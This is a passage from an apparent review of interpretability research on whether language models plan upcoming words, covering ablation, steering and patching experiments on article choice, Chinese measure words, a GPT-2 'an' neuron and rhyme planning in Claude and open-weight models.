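Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair differently. They argue that the compensating parts are already active before the ablation, opposing a signal in proportion to its strength. Suppose the "accountant" feature adds 2 logits to "an", and a later neuron responds to the feature by subtracting 0.8. Ablating the feature also removes the neuron's opposition, so "an" loses only 1.2 logits. The neuron follows the same rule as before, even though the smaller loss looks like partial repair. On this account, the ablation correctly measures the feature's net effect on "an" as 1.2 logits, while its direct effect is 2.

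To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models of seven to nine billion parameters judge statements as true or false, and varied the strength of the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. Of 81 later units that these neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably in proportion to that strength; 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the effects of intermediate strengths fairly well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, which used different components and a different kind of ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task with a one-word answer, so their rule may not apply to the choice of an article.

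Compensation by later layers usually makes an ablation's effects smaller, so it is unlikely to have caused the drop in "an" that Hanna and Ameisen found. It could more plausibly explain why they found no effect on "a". *The Hydra Effect* also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of whichever token is most likely. If they lower "a" less once the "bookkeeper" features are ablated, they could hide a real contribution from those features. Comparing the activations of later features with and without the ablation would show whether this happens.

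### Several features for the same word

A model may represent "accountant" through several features, so ablating one may not change the article it predicts. Suppose two features each add two logits to "an", which leads "a" by three. Ablating either one leaves "an" ahead by one, with a probability of 73%. An experimenter who ablated them separately and recorded only the chosen article would conclude that neither matters. Ablating both puts "a" ahead and reduces the probability of "an" to 27%.

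Hanna and Ameisen ablated together all the planning features they found on an item, which deals with the most obvious form of this problem. But the ablation leaves in place any features at earlier positions and anything the transcoders failed to capture, so the measured drop is more likely to understate the total influence of "accountant" than to exaggerate it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) suggests a way to look for the features that remain. The method removes the main circuit, then tests which previously unimportant components have become important. For the accountant prompt, an experimenter could ablate the known planning features and trace a new graph while they are off. If other "accountant" features now have a strong effect on "an", the experimenter can add them to the set and ablate the whole set together.

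Each feature added to the planning set also makes the intervention more disruptive, so the random control needs to be the same size. If the set grows from five features to twenty, the control should use twenty random features of similar influence. The experimenter should check that the model still writes a sensible noun after the intervention.

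## Ruling out simpler explanations of the article result

Ablating the planned-word features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 uses the coming noun to choose the article. But the same results could arise if the "accountant" features happen to point towards "an", or if the model stores "an accountant" as a single phrase. An ablation might also just disrupt the model, so that it falls back on "a". Experiments can test each of these explanations.

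### A direct push from the noun to the article

An "accountant" feature can raise the logit of "an" without the help of any later feature if its decoder vector points partly along the unembedding vector of "an". For a feature with activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$, the direct push towards "an" and away from "a" is

$$D = a\,d \cdot (u_{an} - u_{a})$$

where $u_{an}$ and $u_{a}$ are the two unembedding vectors. The formula leaves out the constant from the final normalisation.

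Suppose the feature has an activation of 4, and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.30 with $u_{an}$ and 0.05 with $u_{a}$. The push toward "an" is 4 × (0.30 − 0.05), or one logit. If other features have made both articles likely and left "a" ahead by half a logit, this push puts "an" ahead by half a logit and raises its probability from 38% to 62%. This shift can happen without a "say 'an'" feature. If both dot products were 0.30, the push would be zero, because the feature would raise both articles equally.

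If the representation of "accountant" directly raised the probability of "an", it would technically meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since it would be helping to cause "an". But this effect could be an accident of training. "An" and "accountant" often occur close together, so their vectors might have become similar for reasons unrelated to choosing articles. If so, the result would be weak evidence about whether models prepare for other kinds of words.

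To measure the direct push, Hanna and Ameisen repeated their experiments as direct-effects interventions, which freeze all the other features. Ablating "accountant" then cannot change the "say 'an'" features, so any remaining change in the article must come from the direct push. If the direct push were the whole explanation, freezing the other features would not change the ablation's effect on the article.

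The effects were much weaker when the interventions were limited to direct effects. Ablating the noun features reduced the correct article's probability by less, and boosting them lowered that probability as often as it raised it. Most of the noun features' influence on "an" must therefore pass through later parts of the model. Direct-effects interventions were also fairly ineffective on the verb task, though less so than on the article task.

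The result also makes it less likely that the automatic rule selected many features that promote "an" only as the start of a word like "anchor". Such features promote "an" directly, so if the rule had selected many of them, boosting should have raised "an" even with everything else frozen.

However, the test doesn't show which later parts carry the influence. Hanna and Ameisen infer that the "say 'an'" features play an important role, which fits their graphs. A more specific test would ablate "accountant" while freezing only those features and letting the rest of the model change. If the ablation then had little effect on "an", the influence would have to run through the frozen features.

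Hanna and Ameisen also used planning features from the article task to steer the models' continuations of stories from TinyStories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. If these features alone strongly promoted an article, the article should have appeared more often.

This is good evidence against a strong direct effect, but it also limits the claim about planning. The features made the models write a noun without first writing the words that normally lead up to it. In the accountant prompt, the worked example already shows that an article comes next, so the noun features only have to influence which one. A story gives no such cue, and "the accountant" or "her accountant" may fit it better than "an accountant". The "say 'an'" features may need both a noun and a cue that an indefinite article comes next.

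### "An accountant" as one stored phrase

A language model often writes a long word in several tokens. It may represent "accountant" as a whole when it writes "acc", and few people would call this planning the rest of the word. One could argue that "an accountant" is similar because the model has seen the two words together so often that it treats them as a single unit beginning with "an".

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left". A model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog" as a unit, especially as it must first do a subtraction to get the 1.

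The reply weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. "There is 1" is also a common sequence, and a model could do the subtraction first and then retrieve "is 1" as a unit. The model may also use a different method for nouns and articles, which the verb task doesn't test.

Models sometimes write "accountant" even after the wrong article, "a", which is further evidence against stored phrases. If a model could only retrieve "an accountant" as a unit, we wouldn't expect it to write "accountant" after "a". But a model might store the phrase and also be able to produce the noun by itself, so this result doesn't rule out a role for stored phrases before the model has chosen the article.

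Rare nouns would make a better test. "Otologist" (an ear specialist) takes "an", but "an otologist" will appear in a model's training data far less often than "an accountant". If features for rare nouns raise the probability of "an" about as much as features for common nouns do, stored phrases can't explain much of the effect. The experimenter would first have to check that the model can produce the rare noun from its description and that the transcoder has features for it.

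The objection also matters less than it might seem, because to begin the phrase "an accountant" rather than "a bookkeeper", the model must already have information that selects "accountant". Whether to call this planning is partly a question of terminology, but it also affects what to expect on other tasks. A store of common phrases would help a model choose articles but would be of little use for a rhyme eight words away.

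### Swapping one word for another

When the right article is "an", it is hard to rule out that ablation simply damages the model, because a damaged model will probably write "a", and the planning explanation also predicts "a" after an ablation. Damage is a less likely explanation for the boosting results, since it is unlikely to raise the probability of the right article, and boosting random features didn't raise it.

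A swap is a stronger test because its expected result is a particular new word. The experimenter suppresses the features of one planned word, inserts those of another, and checks whether the model now prepares for the second word. A model that was merely disrupted might stop writing the right word, but it would rarely write the one that matches the inserted features.

Hanna and Ameisen's experiment on Chinese measure words was a test of this kind. Horses, cattle, fish and paintings all take different measure words. The ten prompts stop just before the measure word, so the noun hasn't appeared yet. In one, a man sees four knights riding four of something, and in another he sees four farmers driving four of something. Replacing the features for "horse" in the first prompt with those for "cow" from the second should make the model write the measure word for cattle.

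The success rate rose with model size, from 20% to 52.2%. The highest rate is far higher than one would expect from damage if the model normally uses a different measure word in each sentence.

The 20% is harder to interpret, because a swap counted as successful if the model wrote the measure word it had originally written for the other sentence. Chinese has a general measure word, "ge", that goes with many nouns. A small model that wrote "ge" in both sentences would get credit for a successful swap even if the intervention changed nothing. When Hanna and Ameisen scored the swaps against the intended measure words instead, the smaller models did worse and the trend with size became clearer, as one would expect if small models often repeat the same word. A repeat of the experiment should leave out pairs of sentences for which the model originally wrote the same measure word, and include swaps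 with random features for comparison.

The noun feature's direct effect on the next word seems to matter more here than in the English article task, since the swaps kept about half their effect with all other features frozen. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. The one for cattle, for example, literally means "head". A "cow" feature may therefore promote that measure word directly, while other features signal that some measure word should come next. This makes the swaps good evidence that the interventions do more than damage the model, but weaker evidence for a separate step like "say 'an'".

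The sample is also small. Hanna and Ameisen wrote only ten prompts because they knew little Chinese, and they chose prompts for which at least the larger models gave the expected measure words. The 90 possible swaps reuse the same ten sets of features, so one unusually strong or weak set can affect many results.

The same test would be easy to run on English articles, where the direction of the swap matters. Replacing "teller" features with "accountant" features should make the model write "an", which a damaged model would be unlikely to do. The reverse swap is less informative, because it should make the model write "a", and damage would do that too.

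### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues did change articles in both directions, using a simpler method that needs no transcoder. For example, they asked the model which organ people see with, to which it should answer "an eye". They then steered the model towards "heart" at the end of the question and checked whether it wrote "a" instead of "an" before the noun.

Their steering vector is the difference between two averages. Let $\bar{x}_{1}$ be the model's average residual stream vector, at a given layer and position, over questions that lead to the first noun, and $\bar{x}_{2}$ the same average for the second noun. The vector that steers from the first noun to the second is

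$$s_{1 \to 2} = m\,(\bar{x}_{2} - \bar{x}_{1}), \qquad m = 1.5$$

With $m = 1$, the vector is exactly as long as the average difference. Maar and colleagues found that this often works, but that slightly larger values give more consistent results. They attribute this to errors in estimating the averages. Their text describes averages, but their printed formula has sums. A replication should use averages, because summing over 13 questions would make the vector 13 times as long.

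The experiment covers 20 nouns in ten pairs, such as eye and heart, elephant and whale, and airport and hospital. One noun in each pair takes "an" and the other takes "a". Steering in both directions gives 20 ordered pairs. Each noun has 13 suggestive questions for calculating the averages and five for testing. Each pair also has seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for elephant and whale.

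Each question followed two worked examples, one answered with "a bicycle" and the other with "an airplane". This improves on the single worked example in Hanna and Ameisen's article task because each article appears once, so copying doesn't consistently favour either.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with one billion to 32 billion parameters. In all 23, steering from one noun to another made the second noun more frequent and shifted the articles in the predicted direction. When they steered from a noun that takes "an" to one that takes "a", the model wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. Steering the other way had the opposite effect. Damage to the model from steering does not easily explain the increase in "an".

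Steering changed the answers to neutral questions fairly well. On suggestive questions, the second noun appeared much less often than it did in answers to questions about that noun. Maar and colleagues suggest that the plan for the answer is probably spread over several positions and layers, so changing one place affects only part of it. A simpler explanation is that a question about seeing still favours "eye", whatever the experimenter adds to one vector.

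For each model, the researchers tried the middle 80% of layers and three positions: the last word of the question, the question mark and the line break after it. They reported results for the most effective combination, which usually involved the last word. Choosing the best of many combinations tends to exaggerate an effect, unless the experimenter chooses the combination on one set of questions and measures the effect on another. But chance alone is unlikely to produce an effect in the same direction in every model.

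The scoring is also somewhat loose. An answer counts if it contains the noun as a string of letters, so "a bear" would count as a match for "ear". An article counts wherever it appears in the answer, even if it belongs to another noun. Both errors are probably rare because the answers are short, but it would be easy to check for an article followed by the noun.

A more serious objection is that steering may in effect change the question. Questions that lead to "eye" mention seeing, and those that lead to "heart" mention blood or beating, so the difference between the averages contains the topic as well as any representation of the answer. Adding that difference at the end of the question could work much like asking a different question, and the model would then write "a heart" in its usual way, which might be improvisation. Steering on neutral questions doesn't remove the problem, because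 the vector still comes from suggestive ones. A vector that adds "lives in the sea" to a question about endangered mammals will produce "a whale" even if it contains no representation of the word "whale".

Near-synonyms would help separate the effect of the topic from that of the word. "A car" and "an automobile" answer the same questions, so an experimenter could ask the same questions many times and average the activations separately for each answer. The difference between the two averages would contain little information about the topic. If adding that difference to the activations still shifted the article, the model would probably be using a representation of the word itself.

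### Does the number follow from the verb?

Maar and colleagues addressed improvisation more directly in a smaller experiment. They asked Gemma3 27B questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and started its answer with "Now there". The correct answer was 1 for half of the 80 questions and 3 for the other half. They steered the model at the question mark to try to switch it from one answer to the other.

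If the model improvises, steering might change only the verb, and the number would then change to fit the new verb. To test this, Maar and colleagues added "is" to the prompt, without steering, on questions whose answer was 3. The model never wrote "1". With steering, it wrote "1" on some of these questions. In those cases, the steering vector must have affected the number other than through the verb, which suggests that the vector contained a representation of the answer.

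| | Questions with the answer 1 | Questions with the answer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verb without steering | 97.5% | 100% |
| Switched to the other verb | 52.8% | 9.4% |
| Switched to the other number | 0% | 9.0% |

The average effect in this direction was small. In the keys example, steering produced "is" in 93% of answers and "1" in 58%. If that example was one of ten test questions, it alone accounts for nearly all of the 9.4% average for the verb. The evidence for a planned "1" may therefore come from only one or two prompts.

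In the other direction, steering often changed "is" to "are", but the model never went on to write "3". The vector seems to have made the answer plural without specifying a number. This fits better with improvisation, or with a representation that contains only the information needed to choose the verb. Maar and colleagues call their evidence for planning suggestive, and the difference between the two directions supports that caution.

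### The neuron that promotes "an"

In the accountant graph, the last step before the output is a "say 'an'" feature. Years earlier, Miller and Neo (2023) found something similar in GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model with 774 million parameters. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, they set out to explain how a model that writes one token at a time can choose between "a" and "an".

They had trouble finding a prompt for which "an" was the most likely next token. They found none for GPT-2 Small, so they switched to GPT-2 Large. The prompt that worked describes climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then continues: "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an".

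Miller and Neo then used activation patching. They ran the model on the lemon prompt and replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its value from the apple prompt. For each neuron, they calculated how much of the difference between the two prompts it restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{patched} - L_{lemon}}{L_{apple} - L_{lemon}}$$

Here $L$ is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". A recovery of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means it restored the full preference for "an". Patching neuron 892 in layer 31 alone gave a recovery of 50%. Patching the layer's whole MLP gave 49%, so the other neurons in that layer added nothing to the recovery overall.

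Of all the neurons in the model, this one has output weights with the largest dot product with the vector for "an", so the neuron directly raises the logit of "an". On about ten million tokens of varied text, "an" was the model's top prediction more often when the neuron was more active, and always at the highest activations.

The model strongly preferred "a" in the same text. "An" occurred about 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only about 1,500 times. Qwen-3 0.6B and 1.7B, which never write "an" on the article task, may have a similar bias. In the apple prompt, GPT-2 Large also preferred "a" until layer 31. Miller and Neo expect that the earlier layers mostly predict that an article comes next, and that they favor "a" because it is more common.

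But a neuron that promotes "an" represents the next token rather than the noun after it, so it is not a planning feature. A model that chose its articles without planning the noun could use the same neuron. The noun is also easy to guess from the prompt, which already contains "apple". Under Nainani and colleagues' rule about words in the prompt, the example would count as "can't say". Activation patching showed that the neuron matters for this pair of prompts, but not whether the model had represented "apple" as the word it was about to write.

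To find that out, we need to know what activates the neuron. Miller and Neo reported, in reply to a reader, that the model seems to start activating it only from layer 16 onwards, and that no single layer stood out. The neuron's input weights also point partly along the vector for "an". They therefore suspect that it is at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron, which strengthens a preference for "an" created by earlier layers. If so, the choice of article happens before layer 31.

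Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied what activates such neurons. They searched GPT-2 and the Pythia models for "next-token neurons", whose output weights have a large dot product with some token's vector. For each neuron, they collected the 20 texts out of 10,000 that activated it most strongly. They then scored each attention head's contribution by taking the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. A head counted as active on a text if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average.

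Some heads activated a neuron only in particular contexts. One neuron promotes "as", and one head activated it after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not before the "as" in "such as". A neuron that promotes "number" received input from one head in texts about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and from another in texts about phone or passport numbers.

Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then tested whether GPT-4 could use the description to predict the head's activity on new texts. In GPT-2 Large, the average score was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5. Some heads scored much higher, but the average shows that most descriptions were of little use. Ablating a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on texts where the head was active. This difference was statistically significant, but the drops were small, perhaps because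 other heads do the same job or take over after the ablation.

These heads are a plausible mechanism for improvisation. The head that activates the "as" neuron responds to words that have already appeared, and there is no evidence that it uses a representation of what comes after "as". A head could similarly activate an "an" neuron in response to "financial records", without any representation of "accountant". The model would then write the correct article whenever such descriptions usually precede "an".

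A model could also use both routes at once. For Qwen-3, the ablations show that the noun features contribute to "an", but not how much the rest of the context contributes without them. To estimate this, an experimenter could ablate the noun features and measure how much activity remains in the "say 'an'" features, then do the same with a description from the same field whose noun takes "a", such as the one for "teller". If the "say 'an'" features remain more active for "accountant" than for "teller", the model has either another route to the article or noun features that the experimenter missed.

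## Rhyme words chosen a line ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the article task, the planned word comes right after the word it affects. A rhyme word has to be planned much earlier to shape the line that leads up to it. Lindsey and colleagues looked for this early planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote the next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

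"Rabbit" is the seventh word of that line. If the model already represents it at the line break, that representation can influence the six words leading up to it.

### The expected circuit and the one they found

The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. An improvising model would write the first six words without regard to the rhyme, then choose a word that meets both conditions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the researchers set out to show that Claude doesn't plan ahead. They expected an attribution graph with two parallel paths, one for rhyme and one for meaning, that would meet at the end of the line and promote "rabbit".

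When they traced back from "rabbit", however, they found that important parts of the circuit were at the newline token, before the second line had begun. The main route has four steps:

1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words with a similar ending.
2. These activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline.
3. The candidate features activate "say 'rabbit'" features at "starving", the last position before the rhyme.
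4. The "say 'rabbit'" features raise the logit of "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues often found features that stay active over many neighbouring tokens, but the planned-word features in this poem were active only at the newline. The model seems to store other information at newlines too. In their study of harmful requests, for example, "harmful request" features often fired on the newlines after the user's message.

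"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" treats the two candidate rhyme words as a sign of planning, arguing that the model is choosing between alternatives and not just predicting its own output. But an accurate predictor would also give some probability to both words, so the interventions are better evidence of planning.

The graph also contains a feature that typically activates just before "rabbit" but strongly lowers the logit of "rabbit" and raises those of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. Ablating this one could make "rabbit" more likely, which could mislead an experimenter who judged the feature only by when it activates.

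### Changing the planned word at the line break

The researchers first changed features at the newline and measured the probability of the next line's last word. They suppressed features for planned words and rhyme sounds, and inserted features for other words and sounds. These changes strongly affected the probability, which is evidence of forward planning. A different lead-up can't explain the effect, because the researchers kept the words in between fixed, a precaution like supplying "an" by hand before testing for "accountant".

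The researchers then let the model rewrite the whole line. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit", which Maar and colleagues report as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

As with the swaps of Chinese measure words, damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, especially for "green", because that word does not fit the rhyme.

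For each intervention, Lindsey and colleagues estimated the probabilities of the final words from 500 generated lines, so the sampling error is at most about four percentage points in either direction. The larger uncertainty is whether other poems would behave the same way.

Suppression here may also be stronger than the ablation in the article task. Another experiment in the same paper inhibited a group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activation. This pushes the model away from a word, whereas ordinary ablation only removes the support for it.

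### Steering at other positions

To test whether the newline matters, the researchers tried one intervention at each position in turn. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", inserted a "green" feature found in another poem, and measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline.

The "green" feature works six words before "starving", the position where the model chooses the last word, so attention has to carry its influence along the line. This is evidence against a direct push, the first of the simpler explanations for the article result. If the feature mainly raised the logit of "green" at its own position, it should work best at "starving".

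The "rabbit" and "habit" features are inactive at the other positions, so suppressing them there changes little. The test therefore mostly measures the effect of inserting "green".

The test also covers only one poem, and the paper gives no steering strength, as Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?*. The strength matters because an insertion that fails at "starving" might work there if it were stronger. Repeating the test at several strengths would show whether the newline is the only position that works or just the most sensitive one.

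### How "rabbit" affects the words before it

Changing the last word isn't enough to show backward planning, because the model could store "rabbit" at the newline, write the next six words without using it, and retrieve it at the end. Lindsey and colleagues therefore made a second graph, tracing back from "like", which comes three words before "rabbit".

In this graph, the same "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which tend to fire before phrases such as "like a", and these promote "like". A comparison is a convenient way to link a man's hunger to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

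In the version Maar and colleagues give, the line still begins "His hunger was" but ends with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The first three words suit both endings, so they show no visible evidence of backward planning. The planned word may still have influenced them, but an experimenter would need to compare their probabilities with and without the intervention to find out.

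So the couplet meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions over a longer distance than the article task. The result is also harder to explain as a sum of the probabilities of possible continuations, because there are so many possible lines of verse.

Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude also worked backwards in arithmetic. When they gave it a hard problem and a suggested answer, it sometimes chose an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. This resembles writing towards "rabbit", except that the model had to come up with "rabbit" itself, while the suggested answer was already in the prompt. Under Nainani and colleagues' rule, the arithmetic case would therefore count as "can't say".

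### Inserting words into 25 other poems

The researchers also inserted "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in each poem, this would be 35 of 50 lines. They give these examples of successes:

| First line | With "rabbit" inserted | With "green" inserted |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
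| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
| There once was a bot named Claude, | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

None of the new lines rhymes with its first line, so the inserted word overrides the rhyme. "Green" also appears only at the end of each line. If the feature had only made greenness a topic, we would expect the word to appear earlier in some of the lines.

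The examples vary in how well they show backward planning. In the poem about books, "hop and bounce" clearly sets up "rabbit". "Helpful and green" requires much less planning, because "and green" could follow almost any adjective.

One of the "rabbit" lines ends in "hare". Perhaps the researchers counted close synonyms, or included this line because the "green" version of the same poem succeeded. Either way, the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word "rabbit". A test of planned words would be better if it counted exact matches and synonyms separately.

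The 70% also doesn't measure how often Claude plans its own rhymes, because an inserted feature can control the ending of a line even if the model would otherwise have improvised. The researchers found planned-word features already present in about half of the poems they investigated, which is a better guide to how often it plans. For the other half, they say their transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not always plan.

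### Limits of the study

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, which show that a mechanism occurs in some contexts but not how common it is. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes. The detailed evidence about "like" and the newline comes from the carrot couplet. The tests on 25 poems show that the interventions work beyond this couplet, but not that Claude normally prepares a whole line in this way.

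The result is also difficult for others to check because the model's weights are closed and the researchers used their own cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Maar and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot reproduce the findings. An earlier paper by Jacopin, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), describes the result as a single-lab observation until others reproduce it with their own models and tools. Researchers can run similar experiments on open models, but a failure to reproduce the result there could reflect differences in the models or transcoders.

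The researchers don't state how strongly they steered the "green" feature. In another part of the paper, they had to insert features at six times their natural activation, which they call an unnatural strength, to turn antonyms into synonyms. If "green" needed a similar boost, the result may not show how the model normally uses that feature.

The graph traces the rhyme back to "it", the last word of the first line, but the researchers also report no experiment that changes the rhyme information at that position. Such an experiment could show whether the model still uses the first line when it writes "rabbit" or relies on what it has stored at the newline. In most of the open models that Ma and Rui tested, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line and not on the newline, but Claude could use both.

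As in the article task, the graph doesn't explain attention. This gap matters more for rhymes, because the model has to retrieve the planned word from the newline at the right moment. If it retrieved "rabbit" too early, it could write the word in the middle of the line.

### A planned rhyme in a later Claude model

Anthropic studied planned rhymes again in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper uses the Jacobian lens, the tool that showed "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail scenario. Its results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless otherwise noted.

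The Jacobian lens needs no transcoder. For each layer $\ell$, it measures how a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. It then averages this effect over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{final,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying the unembedding vector of "fight" by $J_\ell$ gives a direction for "fight" in layer $\ell$. Moving the activations in this direction tends to make the model more likely to write "fight", either immediately or later. The lens ranks every word in the vocabulary by roughly how far the current activations point in that word's direction. In its basic form, it covers only single-token words.

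The researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." They then exchanged the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the activations, so that three units of "fight" and half a unit of "light", for example, would become half a unit of "fight" and three of "light". After this change, the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

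This result, from a newer model and a different method, is further evidence that a representation of the rhyme word affects an earlier word. But it is only one example, and the visible change begins just one word before the rhyme. The researchers made the exchange at every position, so unlike the test in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it doesn't show that the newline has a special role.

A direct effect is also harder to rule out here, because "morning light" is a common phrase and the direction for "light" may itself make "morning" more likely. The researchers checked for a similar problem in factual questions, such as one where the model had to identify the animal that spins webs before giving its number of legs. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, but the direction for "ant" might already have contained some "6". If so, exchanging the animals should take effect at the same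 depth in the model as exchanging the numbers. Across such questions, exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

The same check would be useful for the couplet. It would compare the layers where exchanging "fight" for "light" works with those where exchanging "coming" for "morning" works. If exchanging the rhyme words works in clearly earlier layers, the model probably uses the planned rhyme to choose the word before it. Making the exchange only at the newline would then show whether the plan is already in place when the line begins.

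## Repeating the rhyme test on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the "rabbit" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but several groups have run similar tests on models with public weights. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, while Hanna and Ameisen see little backward planning in couplets. Ma and Rui found only one model that uses a rhyme stored at the line break, and Nainani and colleagues found improvisation.

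The studies differ in what they changed and where:

| Study | Models | Couplets tested | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | drawn from 985 first lines | rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, 1B to 32B | 200 first lines in ten rhyme families | the vector at the first line's last word or at the line break |
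| Ma and Rui | 14 models from the same families, 0.6B to 70B | five pairs of first lines | the same two vectors |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | a few four-line poems per model | features for single words, at every position |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | the carrot couplet | features for words the model wrote later |

### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write first lines on 43 topics, so that the tested models could not complete famous couplets from memory. Each model then wrote a second line. A program looked up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary and checked whether their vowels and final consonants matched. Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if only the vowels had to match, while the smallest models mostly failed.

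The researchers traced attribution graphs from the rhyme word for up to 100 successful couplets per model. One of these begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and Qwen-3 14B continued "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In the larger models, the circuit works like this:

1. At "stayed", features for the sound of the word are active, along with "end of line" features.
2. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan.
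3. Towards the end of that line, "near end of line" features become active. They make attention heads look back to the position with the "end of line" features.
4. The heads copy the sound features into the second line, where they raise the logits of rhyming words such as "laid".

Qwen-3 represents a rhyme like "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final "d". So these features describe how the last word should sound, not which word it will be. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.

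Interventions support this account. Hanna and Ameisen selected couplets that the unmodified models always rhymed. When they multiplied the "end of line" features at the end of the first line by −5, all models above 0.6B rhymed less than 20% of the time. Suppressing the "near end of line" features in the second line reduced rhyming similarly. The lines stayed fluent in both cases, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the effect.

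Multiplying the "near end of line" features by five instead made the models produce a rhyme more than two tokens early. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

A model with this circuit can write most of the line without regard to the rhyme. It retrieves the rhyming sound near the end of the line, much as an improvising model would.

### The last word or the line break

In Claude, changing the planned word worked only at the line break. To test whether open models also store the rhyme there, Ma and Rui used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the first lines are "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and "She felt a sudden sense of fear,", and both prompts continue with "and hoped that". The researchers copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the model then rhymed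 with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

These are the results for patching one position at all layers:

| Model | Rhymes with the new word after patching the last word | After patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3 27B responded strongly to patching at the line break. In tests of one layer at a time, patching at the last word worked in the early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30. The effect of patching at the line break rose at the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33. With only five pairs of prompts, the 95% confidence interval for that peak is 48% to 78%.

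Maar and colleagues reached much the same conclusion by steering. They computed steering vectors as in their article experiment, using 85 first lines per rhyme family, then tested each vector on 20 other lines and sampled 50 continuations of each. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, typically in early layers. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, so the two studies don't conflict on this point.

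The success at the last word is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. In the early layers, the vector at "fright" mostly encodes the word "fright". Replacing it with the vector for "fear" is nearly the same as editing the prompt, so any model that can rhyme should change its rhyme to match, whether or not it plans. The result shows that the models get the rhyme from the last word, but not that they have already chosen a word to rhyme with it.

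The line break is a better place to test because it is the same token in every prompt, so any difference in its vector between prompts must have been computed by the model. That difference could still be just a copy of the sound of "fright", with no particular rhyme word chosen.

Even Gemma3 27B doesn't rely on the line break alone to rhyme. Maar and colleagues prevented later positions from attending to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model could still rhyme well unless both were blocked. An experimenter who ablated only the line break might wrongly conclude that the model stores nothing useful there.

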